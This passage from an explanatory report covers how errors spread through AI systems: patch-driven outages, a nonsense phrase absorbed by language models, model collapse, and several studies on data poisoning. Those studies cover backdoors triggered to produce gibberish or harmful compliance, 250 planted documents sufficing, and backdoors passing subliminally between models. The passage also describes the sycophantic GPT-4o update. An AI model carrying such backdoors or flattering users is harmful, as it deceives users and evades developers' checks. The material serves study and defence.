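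The growth in patches is much better established. Stanciuc notes that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400 flaws, compared with about 170 a year before. That increase would cause more outages even if each fix were as reliable as before. Suppose each fix independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking something important at a given company. The chance of at least one breakdown would be 16% with 170 fixes and 75% with 1,400.

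Rushing patches adds to the risk. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a security company, says in Reuters' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) that emergency patches go into core systems within hours, often without full testing. Like CrowdStrike, companies that do this skip the staged rollout that would have limited the damage in its case, because every hour of testing leaves a known flaw open.

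Fixes for most of those flaws could probably wait. Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck counted about 100,000 flaws publicly disclosed in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or 1.4%. But nobody can be sure in advance which ones attackers will use.

If the patch theory is right, AI contributed to some of these outages without making a mistake. The flaws the models reported were real, as far as anyone has shown, and the damage came from the number of changes people made in a hurry. An AI may also have written some of the faulty patches, but none of these accounts shows that it did. The outages are therefore weak evidence about false AI output passing down a chain, but they do show that correct AI output can overload the checks downstream.

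### What carries over to chains of AI systems

Engineers at Cloudflare and CrowdStrike knew within minutes that something was wrong, because machines were crashing. The exchange's computers could detect the falling price. Staged rollouts, pauses and rollbacks all depend on signals like these, but a false sentence seldom causes a crash. The invented package name react-codeshift, for example, spread for three months before anyone raised an alarm. A language model's error is more like the failure of Cloudflare's older program, which kept running and gave every visitor a score of zero, than that of the newer program, which crashed.

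A staged rollout still works for AI systems if someone checks the first stage's output against the correct answers, but finding rare errors takes many checks. If an update makes one answer in a thousand wrong, a reviewer who checks 500 answers has a 39% chance of seeing a wrong one. The reviewer would need to check about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance.

The reviewer also has to measure the right thing. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. Automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had both produced good results, partly because users liked the answers. A few expert testers had felt that something was wrong. OpenAI began a rollback three days after the release, once the problem was publicly obvious.

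Pre-trade limits carry over best to AI systems because they don't depend on knowing whether a statement is true. A cap on the value of rush orders would hold back the order for 105,000 units in the supply-chain example, regardless of the forecast the agent used. Knight's losses suggest also capping the total value of an agent's actions, since thousands of small refunds can do damage too. But limits only work on actions with a measurable size, so they offer no protection against wrong advice or a false claim in a report.

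A pause needs a trigger, and most AI chains have no signal as clear as a price. An operator could instead track how often an agent takes some action, and stop the chain if, for example, the agent suddenly issued ten times as many refunds as usual. The flash crash suggests stopping the whole chain at once, because if agents stop one by one, the rest keep working with missing input. The magnet effect is probably less of a concern, because it requires participants who foresee the pause and gain by acting before it. That may be true of agents that trade or bid against each other, but not of agents that write a report together.

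Rollback worked at Cloudflare because the fault was in one file and the engineers had a good copy. A false claim that has passed through several agents may be harder to undo, because each agent may have used it differently and some may have already acted on it. For example, correcting the listing on Google News would not have returned shares to people who had sold them for $3.

The false report of United's bankruptcy is the closest of the five events to an AI cascade, because a plausible but false claim passed through automated systems that could not tell it was false. It ended quickly because the share price collapsed in public and the airline knew the truth. An error like the wrong cost figure in the Boeing report might have no such visible effect, and Boeing might never see the report.

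## How does an error get into training data, and how long does it stay?

Cloudflare's engineers ended most of their outage by restoring an old file. An error that a language model has learned is harder to undo, because no single part of the model contains it. A model's weights are the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training adjusts them slightly for each piece of text, in the same way whether or not the text is correct. The best-documented example of a learned error is a nonexistent laboratory technique.

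### A technique that nobody uses

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is a nonsense phrase that resembles the name of a standard scientific method, scanning electron microscopy. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a published paper and reported it in November 2022 on PubPeer, a site where people comment on research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who investigates scientific fraud, found it in several more papers and suggested that it came from a 1959 article printed in two columns, where "vegetative" in the left column is directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. A program that read straight across the page would join them.

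In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the phrase to scans of two papers from the 1950s. They also found what looks like a second, unrelated origin. Two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019 used the phrase in their English captions and abstracts, probably through a mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by one dot.

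By April 2025, Google Scholar listed 22 papers containing "vegetative electron microscopy", so many reviewers and editors had let the phrase pass. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about a 2024 paper, the publisher replied that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", even though the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction.

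Snoswell and colleagues tested which language models had absorbed the phrase by giving them snippets of the old papers and seeing how they continued the text. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, consistently produced the phrase, but the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5, both from 2024, still had the error.

The difference between the older models and GPT-3 suggested that the phrase came from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that OpenAI had named as a source for GPT-3. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) puts the archive's size at more than 9.5 million gigabytes, collected since 2008. The inference is reasonable but not certain, because GPT-3 was also about a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Larger models memorize rare text better, so GPT-2 might not have learned the phrase even if its training data had contained it.

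The test also doesn't show how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a model. Two are older than GPT-3. Another, which Springer Nature retracted in 2024, matched an advertisement selling authorship of it, and Magazinov suspects that a network of fraudsters copied text from one paper to the next. Either authors' use of language models or copying between papers could explain why the phrase became more common in the 2020s.

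### Why the phrase is hard to remove

Few people outside large companies have the computing power to search an archive of that size, and most developers don't publish what they trained on. Snoswell and colleagues point out that a keyword filter that deleted every page with the phrase would also delete the articles that explain the mistake. A model trained on the filtered text would probably not use the phrase, but it couldn't warn a user who did.

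Errors that nobody has noticed are the larger problem. The researchers could date this error because they already knew what to look for. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real* notes that their method cannot find an unknown error.

The phrase turned up in models released over about four years. Developers usually train a new generation of models from raw text, so each model probably learned the phrase from the same archive rather than from an earlier model. If so, an error lasts in one model for as long as people use that model. It also keeps coming back in new models for as long as the source stays in the data, so withdrawing a model and removing the source are separate problems.

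The tested models are now old, and there seems to be no published test of current ones. Newer models may do better, because much of the web text containing the phrase now describes it as a mistake.

### How few documents are enough?

Nobody knows how many copies of the misread pages GPT-3 was trained on, but researchers who plant a fault themselves can count the copies. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, by Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

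Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into the training text. The documents created a backdoor, a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. An affected model wrote gibberish when the trigger was present and normal text otherwise.

Planting 250 documents was enough to affect models of every size tested, and planting 100 was not enough at any size. Larger models usually train on more text, and the 13-billion-parameter model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up just 0.00016% of its training text. The share of planted text was therefore not what mattered, since the largest model would then have been the hardest to affect.

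Someone reading random samples would be unlikely to find the 250 planted documents. If the other documents were about as long as the planted ones, the largest model's training data contained about 155 million documents. A person who read 10,000 of them at random would have had a 1.6% chance of seeing at least one of the 250.

The number of documents also mattered more than their share in two other tests. In one, Souly and colleagues trained a partly trained model to switch from English to German whenever a trigger appeared. The other test was on fine-tuning, a later and shorter stage of training in which developers teach a finished model how to behave. The fault made a model comply with harmful requests whenever the trigger was present, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

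Souly and colleagues also measured how long a fault lasts by continuing to train the model on clean text alone after it had learned to switch to German. The fault faded slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed in the planted documents. They had only three cases and did not draw a general rule from them.

The study did not test whether a fault learned this early survives the safety training that commercial models go through, and Souly and colleagues describe earlier findings on this as inconclusive. Their largest model is also small by current standards. The faults they tested, gibberish and a change of language, are simple, and a more complicated one might need more documents. They also assumed that the planted documents would reach the training data, although developers discard a lot of web text before training.

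### False statements that compete with true ones

A backdoor of this kind is unusual because no clean text contradicts it. If the trigger appears nowhere else, the planted documents are the model's only evidence of what should follow it. But a false claim about a common medicine appears alongside thousands of true ones, so its share of the text may matter more than the number of copies.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues put false medical information into a dataset that many developers use to train language models, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025). NYU Langone Health, where some of the team work, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm from the model's answers.

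In the data for Souly and colleagues' largest model, 0.001% would be about 1,500 documents of the length they planted, which is six times their 250 but still very few. The two experiments used different faults and measured them differently, so the ratio is not an estimate of how much harder it is to teach a model a false fact than a backdoor. Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, considers its reliance on a single training dataset a significant limitation.

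Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (*Nature Communications*, 2025) reports that models fine-tuned on altered medical data scored about the same as before on standard benchmarks. This is unsurprising because a model can be wrong about a few treatments and still score well on a broad test.

Alber and colleagues' defence checks the model's answers instead of its training data. It uses a knowledge graph, a database of relationships between things, such as a drug and the diseases it treats. If the model recommends a drug for a disease, the defence looks for that link in the graph and flags the answer if there is none. *Don't Trust Doctor LLM* reports that this defence could catch around nine-tenths of the harmful content.

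The graph works as a check because its facts don't come from the model. *Data poisoning a threat to medical LLMs* describes this as independent verification. The operator doesn't need to know which document caused an error, or whether anyone planted it. But a graph covers only what its makers have entered, so such a filter may also flag a correct statement about a new treatment.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

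Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. They can filter that text first, but a filter works only if it can detect the bad material. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pick up a trait from data seemingly unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure in which researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining answers and ask for its favourite animal. The student often answers "cat", although no training example mentioned an animal. In one of the paper's own tests, the teacher was told that it loved wolves, and the share of the student's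 answers that mentioned wolves rose from 9% to 50%.

The usual explanation is that a model's weights link things that have no logical connection. Making the teacher favour cats also slightly changes which numbers it tends to produce. If the student started with the same weights, it has the same accidental links, so training it to produce those numbers also makes it favour cats more. In support, Cloud and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, learning from the teacher's output moves a student with the same starting weights closer to the teacher. They found no transfer between models with different starting weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that rearranging the numbers or paraphrasing the teacher's text eliminated the effect in earlier experiments.

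Later work has weakened the condition on starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) ran thousands of trials with small open models from the Pythia and OLMo families. They compared each student with control students trained on an unaffected model's numbers, and counted how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did.

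| Teacher and student | Runs in which the student beat every control | Median rise in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights, text in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

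Several times more students beat every control than luck would explain, so transfer does occur without shared starting weights, though it is usually very weak. It was occasionally strong, with a rise of 61 points in the most extreme run between Pythia models that shared neither starting weights nor text order.

In the OLMo models, the median rise was 9.6 points when teacher and student were the same model and between 2 and 3.5 points otherwise, whether or not they had started from the same weights. The rise may therefore depend mostly on the two models being identical, not just on their sharing starting weights.

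The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found it with LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, but not when they trained all the weights. It also mostly disappeared when the student's system instructions changed between training and testing. The wolf figure dropped from 50% to 13% when they tested the student without any instructions.

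Tang and colleagues did transfer a trait when they trained all 160 million weights of a model. The two teams used different models, so both results may be right. Even if the effect required LoRA, it would matter in practice because many developers use LoRA to adapt models.

A trait can pass through more than one generation of student models. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) trained a chain of models in which each student became the next one's teacher. When the trait reached the first student, it weakened slowly along the chain but did not disappear. This differs from the gradual decline in quality that may come from repeated training on model output, because a specific trait survives.

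Most of these experiments used a fondness for some animal, which is not an error, but *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites earlier work in which backdoors passed from teacher to student in the same way. A fault like the one Souly and colleagues planted might therefore reach a second model whose developer never saw the planted documents. There is much less reason to think that a single false statement, such as the name of an invented microscopy technique, would pass through a list of numbers.

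### What a filter can still do

A filter that deletes every mention of cats can't stop a preference for cats from passing through training data made of numbers. A filter for odd patterns in the numbers might not stop it either. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher model's sequences with random numbers, keeping only how often the teacher had used each number. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. Similar changes in earlier studies had also removed most of the effect, so rearranging the data helps in some models and not in others.

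Knowing which model wrote a dataset is a better guide to whether it will pass on an error. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), subliminal learning appears most consistently when teacher and student come from the same model. A developer with this knowledge can avoid using the dataset to train the teacher's close relatives, at least if the teacher has a known fault. This is inconvenient because a company's own models are the obvious source of training data for its next ones.

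It is also an incomplete defence. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between different model families through filtered English text, which can carry far more meaning than numbers. They also tested a method in which the student writes the text and the teacher only supplies the probability of each possible next word. Filtering the text helps little there, because the teacher wrote none of it. Removing animal names from the probabilities sharply reduced the transfer but did not end it when teacher and student were the same model.

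A developer can also check the student after training. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* describes a way to identify an acquired trait from the change in the student's weights, without access to the training data. That would help a company that has bought a fine-tuned model and doesn't know what it was trained on.

### Reference pages that machines write and read

Machine-written text has been a problem on the Wikipedia edition in Greenlandic, a language with roughly 60,000 speakers. The Wikimedia Foundation's language committee agreed to close the edition. Its reasons, quoted in *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, were that only one or two Greenlandic speakers had contributed in twenty years and that most articles were short or unintelligible. Experimental translation programs, and more recently tools like Google Translate, had frequently produced nonsense.

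Translation systems learn a language from text on the web, and for small languages Wikipedia is sometimes the largest source. A bad translation can therefore be published as a Wikipedia article and then become training data for the next translation system. This puts Greenlandic and other languages at risk. Volunteers who work on four African-language editions of Wikipedia told *MIT Technology Review* that 40% to 60% of the articles were uncorrected machine translations.

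Those shares are tens of thousands of times larger than the 0.001% in Alber and colleagues' study. A small language also has little other text to contradict the errors and few readers who might correct them. Both halves of the loop are well documented, but nobody seems to have measured how much it has worsened translation. Closing the Greenlandic edition prevents new articles, but web archives made before the closure presumably still contain the old ones.

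This loop can also run faster, without any training, when a model cites text that another AI wrote. Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia written by AI and run by Elon Musk's company xAI, had more than six million articles by mid-January 2026, according to EDMO's *Elon Musk's latest move*. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* in which GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia on subjects such as Iran and a historian who had been an expert witness.

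PolitiFact found that Grokipedia's articles often come almost entirely from Wikipedia. An error in Wikipedia could therefore reach a user through both sites and look as if two sources had confirmed it. But a model that looks up a page while answering a question may not have learned its contents. The operator can block the site to stop the error coming from there, whereas removing an error from the model's weights would require further training.

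### Accidents and attacks

A model learns from a document in the same way whether its author was careless or malicious. The main result of Souly and colleagues' study, that a very small share of the training text can be enough to affect a model, should therefore apply to accidents too. The figure of 250 documents applies less well, because an attacker can repeat a fault as often as necessary, while a scanning error may occur only once or twice unless people copy it.

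They sometimes copy an error nearly that often, as they did with the react-codeshift command. But many of those copies were forks of one project, and developers normally remove duplicates from training data. The command also had no unusual trigger, and correct instructions for similar tools would have competed with it.

Accidental errors are easier to find than backdoors once someone suspects them, because they appear in ordinary use. Anyone could search for "vegetative electron microscopy", and Retraction Watch describes a screening tool that now looks for it among 130 million articles every week. A backdoor has no visible effect until someone enters the trigger, so a developer could test a model thoroughly and never see it.

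A keyword filter also works better on accidental errors than on deliberate ones, because an attacker who knows about the filter can change the wording. But Souly and colleagues note that the defender has an advantage, because the attacker has to choose the planted documents first and the defender can then examine both the data and the finished model. A check on the model's answers, such as the knowledge graph, applies equally to accidental and deliberate errors.

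Attackers can also exploit errors that enter training data by accident. Shing-hon Lau, who manages an AI security team at Carnegie Mellon University, told Freethink that if a language model learned a coding mistake, it might repeat it in everything it helped to write. An attacker who found the weakness in one program could then look for it in the others.

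## Do models trained on other models' output get steadily worse?

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" kept reappearing in new language models, probably because each learned it from the same web archive. Model collapse does damage more slowly and doesn't require a faulty document. If each new model learns from text that an earlier one wrote, small losses in every generation can add up. The total loss depends mostly on whether developers keep the older data.

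### A bell curve that narrows

A bell curve is defined by two numbers, its centre and its variance, which measures how wide it is. Suppose a researcher draws 100 values from a bell curve and uses their centre and variance to define a new curve. The researcher then discards those values, draws 100 from the new curve and repeats the process. This is a miniature version of training each model on the previous model's output.

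The simplest estimate of variance is the average squared distance of the values from their own centre. It tends to come out slightly low, because the values lie closer to their own centre than to the true one. With n values, the expected variance shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n in each round, so after k rounds

expected variance = original variance × (1 − 1/n)^k

With n = 100, about 37% of the variance is left on average after 100 rounds. A few high-variance runs raise that average, so most runs keep less, typically about 13%.

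Statisticians usually correct the low variance estimate by dividing by n − 1 instead of n. The expected variance then stays constant, but Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that the variance in a single run still shrinks to zero if the sample size never changes. Each round raises or lowers the variance by some percentage, and a 10% loss followed by a 10% gain leaves 99% of the original variance. The average stays constant only because the variance becomes extremely large in a few runs.

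Larger samples slow the process. With 10,000 values in each round and the simple estimate, 99% of the variance remains after 100 rounds. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) shows that the time a curve takes to collapse grows roughly in proportion to the sample size.

### Why rare cases go first

The simplest language model records how often each word occurs in a text, then writes a new text of the same length by drawing words at those rates. A word that occurs once in the original has a 37% chance of not being drawn. If it isn't drawn, a model trained on the new text records its rate as zero, and no later text can contain it. A word that occurs 1,000 times might occur 970 or 1,030 times in the next text, but it won't disappear.

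Suresh and colleagues give a formula for how long a word lasts if each new text replaces the previous one. It produces these chances of survival for words that are rare compared with the length of the text:

| Occurrences in the original text | Still present after 10 rounds | Still present after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 10 | 82% | 18% |
| 100 | Almost 100% | 86% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

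A word's risk of disappearing depends on how many times it occurs, not on the length of the text. A word that occurs ten times in a trillion-word archive is just as likely to disappear as one that occurs ten times in a single book.

Real language models do more than count words, and they can produce combinations that were not in their training data, so the table shows which losses come first but not how fast they would occur in a real model.

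### The experiment behind the claim

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) is the best-known evidence that language models get steadily worse when trained on other models' output. It distinguishes early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output barely resembles the original data.

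The researchers used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta with 125 million weights, and fine-tuned it on a collection of Wikipedia articles. They then split the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model generate the next 64 after each block. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on that dataset, used it to generate another, and repeated the process for several generations.

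Shumailov and colleagues measured each generation's perplexity on real Wikipedia text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely ones. When later generations were trained without any of the original articles, perplexity rose from 20 to 28. When a random 10% of the original data was mixed into each generation's training, performance fell only slightly.

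In one sample, the ninth-generation model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The scores suggest less damage than this sample does. OPT-125m had a perplexity of 115 before any fine-tuning, so even the models trained on artificial text had learned most of the task.

The decline was not steady either. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, looked at the results in a 2023 version of the paper. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

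Some of the loss may also come from how the models generated text. They used beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random, so it leaves out unusual text even before any retraining. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, make the general point that settings which make output more predictable remove rare material from the next training set. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether repeated phrases were to blame by penalising repetition, but this made the results worse, doubling perplexity compared with the original.

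### Replacing old data or adding to it

Older web data remains available when developers train a new model. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares the usual experiment, in which each model generation's output replaces the earlier data, with one that adds the output to the earlier data.

Researchers trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. When model-generated stories replaced the old ones in the training data, the models' error on held-out stories rose with each generation. When the generated stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed the same or fell. The larger amount of data did not fully explain this, because models trained on an equally large set of only generated stories still got worse, though more slowly.

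The reason is clearest in a linear model, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Noise in the data makes the first fit slightly wrong, with an expected squared error of E. The fitted model then labels a new batch of data, with fresh noise added to the labels, and the next model learns from those labels.

If the new batch replaces the old one, each model starts from its predecessor's mistake and adds an independent one of the same size. The error after n rounds is therefore n × E. If the batches accumulate, the batch from round i makes up only 1/i of the data. Its noise shifts the fit 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error, which gives

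error = E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, however many rounds there are.

| Rounds | New batch replaces old | Larger and larger artificial batches replace old | All batches accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 E | 1.0 E | 1.0 E |
| 10 | 10 E | 2.9 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100 E | 5.2 E | 1.63 E |

Later work supports the result. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which keeping the original data limited the error. In *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that collapse is unavoidable when a simple language model is trained only on artificial data. They also estimate how much artificial data a developer can mix with real data before collapse sets in.

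Even when the error has a limit, artificial data can leave a model worse off. In the linear model, adding 99 artificial batches to one real batch raises the error from E to 1.63 E, because the artificial data add lasting error and no new information. A hundred real batches would have reduced the error to about a hundredth of E.

Even when Gerstgrasser and colleagues kept the original data, the error of a model trained to generate pictures of faces rose slowly as the data accumulated. Later generations of the model kept major differences between faces but stopped producing details such as glasses.

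### When more data stop helping

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, study a single generation trained on a mixture of real and artificial data. They ask whether the model keeps improving as the total amount of data grows but the artificial share stays fixed. For a linear model with plenty of data, they find

error ≈ σ²d/n + p²c²

The first term depends on the noise in the data (σ²), the number of weights the model has to learn (d) and the number of examples (n), and it shrinks as n grows. The second term depends on the share of the data that is artificial (p) and on how far the artificial data's underlying rule differs from the real one (c²), so more data cannot reduce it.

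Suppose σ² and c² are both 1 and the model has 100 weights. If 10% of the data are artificial, the second term is 0.01, which is half of the error when there are 10,000 examples. If 1% are artificial, the term is 0.0001 and doesn't reach half of the error until there are a million examples. A small share of artificial data therefore does very little harm at first, but it eventually stops improvement. Giving the artificial examples less weight in training doesn't remove the limit unless their weight falls to nearly zero.

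Dohmatob and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-2 on children's stories. Adding artificial stories slowed the improvement that normally comes with more training data. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but did not run the experiment far enough to show that.

None of this contradicts Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who found that accumulating data kept the error bounded but did not reduce it. They use "collapse" to mean an error that rises without limit, while the other paper uses it to mean an error that stops falling. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight meanings of the word in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The team that ran the experiment called this collapse, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited the same graph as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

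Schaeffer and colleagues then judged each meaning under conditions they consider realistic: training sets keep growing, filters improve, and artificial text accumulates alongside real text. They conclude that a catastrophic or unlimited rise in error is unlikely. They expect models to lose some rare material but don't know how much or how quickly, and they leave open whether extra data will become less useful. Schaeffer also co-wrote Gerstgrasser's paper, so this assessment is not neutral, but the objection to experiments that discard all earlier data is sound.

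Their argument that collapse is slow needs more caution, because it concerns only the last stage, when every text consists of a single repeated word. In the word-counting model, the time to reach that stage grows with the size of the training data. They calculate that with today's archives, developers could train trillions of models before noticing that this collapse had begun. But if each new text replaced the old, a word that occurs ten times would probably disappear within 100 rounds, whatever the size of the archive. Keeping the original text prevents this, because the word then always remains in the data.

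### Models that learn from each other

Most of this research studies a single model that learns from its own output, but web text comes from many models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) represent a group of models as a network, with an arrow from each model to every model that learns from it. They count a model as collapsed if its error grows without limit compared with that of a model trained on the same amount of real data.

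In their analysis, collapse depends on whether information from a stable source can reach each model. A stable source is either real data or a model that nobody retrains. A model that learns from others collapses if no stable source reaches it, even indirectly, or if it learns, directly or indirectly, from another model that no stable source reaches.

If models A, B and C learn only from each other, all three collapse. Suppose a fourth model, D, learns mainly from real data but takes a tenth of its training data from C. In the linear case, D inherits a tenth of C's deviation from the truth, and therefore a hundredth of C's squared error. As C's error grows without limit, D's does too, though more slowly, so a large share of real data is not enough to protect D. But a model trained entirely on artificial data can remain sound if all of that data ultimately comes from stable sources.

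Adding one link between models can make a whole group collapse. In another example, several models learn from one fixed teacher and none collapses. If the teacher then starts learning from one of its students, it is no longer a stable source, and every model in the group collapses, including one that also learns from real data.

These results describe what happens after an unlimited number of rounds. They also assume that each link keeps supplying at least a fixed share of the training data, and that the amount of data grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Real training sets have grown much faster. Schaeffer and colleagues note that Meta's grew from 1.4 trillion to 15 trillion tokens over three versions of its Llama model. The theory is therefore a better guide to which links are risky than to how soon a model would fail. A developer who buys artificial data should ask what the supplier's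 models were trained on, as well as how much real data its own training set contains.

### Losing information before training begins

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) shows that training the final model on real data can fail to repair the damage if an earlier step has already discarded something.

Zhang and Chen use a dataset of 71 observations, each with measurements of 4,088 genes. With so many measurements for so few cases, statisticians often start by screening, which means ranking the measurements by how closely each is related to the outcome and fitting a model to only the highest-ranked ones. Zhang and Chen replaced the real outcomes with a model's predictions, trained the next model on those predictions, and repeated this over several generations. They then screened the genes against the latest predictions.

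As the predictions drifted from the real outcomes, the screening chose different genes. Zhang and Chen fitted a final model to the chosen genes using the real outcomes, and it still predicted less accurately than before. Later fits could not use relevant genes that the screening had dropped. The pattern appeared with three screening methods when results were averaged over 100 splits of the data.

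Keeping real outcomes for a fixed share of the observations reduces the problem. Keeping all the earlier data can prevent it, but only if the relevant measurements still rank above the irrelevant ones in the combined data. Once the ranking has reversed, a larger sample makes the wrong ranking more certain. The experiment used small statistical models, but language-model developers also select data before training. A filter that relies on an earlier model could discard useful material in a similar way.

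### Artificial data in ordinary use

Nobody can measure precisely how much AI text reaches training data, because detectors make mistakes and much of what chatbots write stays in private conversations. Schaeffer and colleagues use a figure Sam Altman of OpenAI gave in February 2024, about 100 billion words a day, which they put at a thousandth of everything people produce. The figure is old and includes generated words that were never published. The share of AI text can be far higher where there is little human text, such as in the small-language Wikipedias full of machine translations. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that AI text has also reached test datasets and the work of paid human annotators, which developers might otherwise treat as a safe source of human data.

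Developers use artificial data on purpose. In distillation, they train a small, cheap model on a larger model's answers. They also use language models' own output to improve them. Hospitals and researchers use artificial patient records where privacy rules restrict access to real ones.

Even experiments on collapse have used model-written text as their original data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues started with children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Dohmatob and colleagues started with text from Mixtral, another language model. Very small models trained on the GPT stories can write simple, coherent English. Training on another model's output is therefore not harmful in itself, at least when a better model writes the text and someone has chosen what it should write.

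Filters can make artificial data more useful. Ott describes systems in which a verifier accepts or rejects each piece of generated text before it enters the training set. Like other checks, this works best when the verifier doesn't rely on the model's own knowledge, as when a program runs generated code against tests or a proof checker rejects an invalid proof. Developers can also use detectors to give suspected AI text less weight, or look for watermarks, hidden patterns that only some models add to their output.

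But a filter can only remove text, so it cannot restore a rare subject that the model never wrote about. It may make the loss worse if it tends to keep typical examples. Zhang and Chen cite a 2026 study by Qiao and colleagues in which biased selection sped up collapse. Dohmatob and colleagues wrote in 2024 that no one had yet rigorously studied how well such filters prevent collapse.

Leading models have improved greatly since Shumailov and colleagues first warned about collapse, so AI text on the web has evidently not made them steadily worse. That doesn't rule out losses on rare subjects, which an average score can hide. If 1% of the questions in a test are about rare subjects and a model's accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, its overall score drops by only 0.4 percentage points.

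### Missing facts and false ones

Someone who suspects a false claim can search for it, as one screening tool already does for the microscopy phrase. Model collapse is harder to find this way because it mostly shows up as missing content. A model that has stopped mentioning a rare disease may write nothing false about it, so a fact-checker such as Alber and colleagues' knowledge graph would have nothing to flag. Outright errors can follow, since Shumailov and colleagues found that later generations also wrote text the first model would never have produced. But no single document caused these errors, so deleting one would not remove them.

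A developer can look for the loss by comparing each new model with earlier ones on a fixed set of real examples and scoring rare subjects separately. Xie and Hu also suggest watching for less varied word sequences and a growing preference for common words.

A text can also lose details without any training, as the news article did when it passed through 100 calls to the same model. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse because the model itself doesn't change. Its analysis doesn't settle whether repeated rewriting makes sentences more or less varied. An operator can undo the damage by going back to the original text, but if a model has lost something in training, its developer has to retrain it on data that still contain the missing material.

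For that reason, an archive of text from before AI writing became common is valuable protection against model collapse. It doesn't protect against older errors, because it may contain the scanned pages that produced "vegetative electron microscopy". A developer who keeps the archive for its coverage of rare subjects still has to find and remove or correct any such pages.

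## Could such a cascade become a catastrophe?

A catastrophe here means very large-scale harm that people cannot undo, such as mass deaths or a lasting loss of control over systems that society depends on. No known AI error cascade has come close to that. A developer whose model has collapsed can retrain it on older data, and engineers reversed the CrowdStrike and Cloudflare outages within hours or days. The case for concern rests mostly on theories of complex systems, in which a long record of small failures is poor evidence of how bad the worst one could be.

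### Accidents that nobody can foresee

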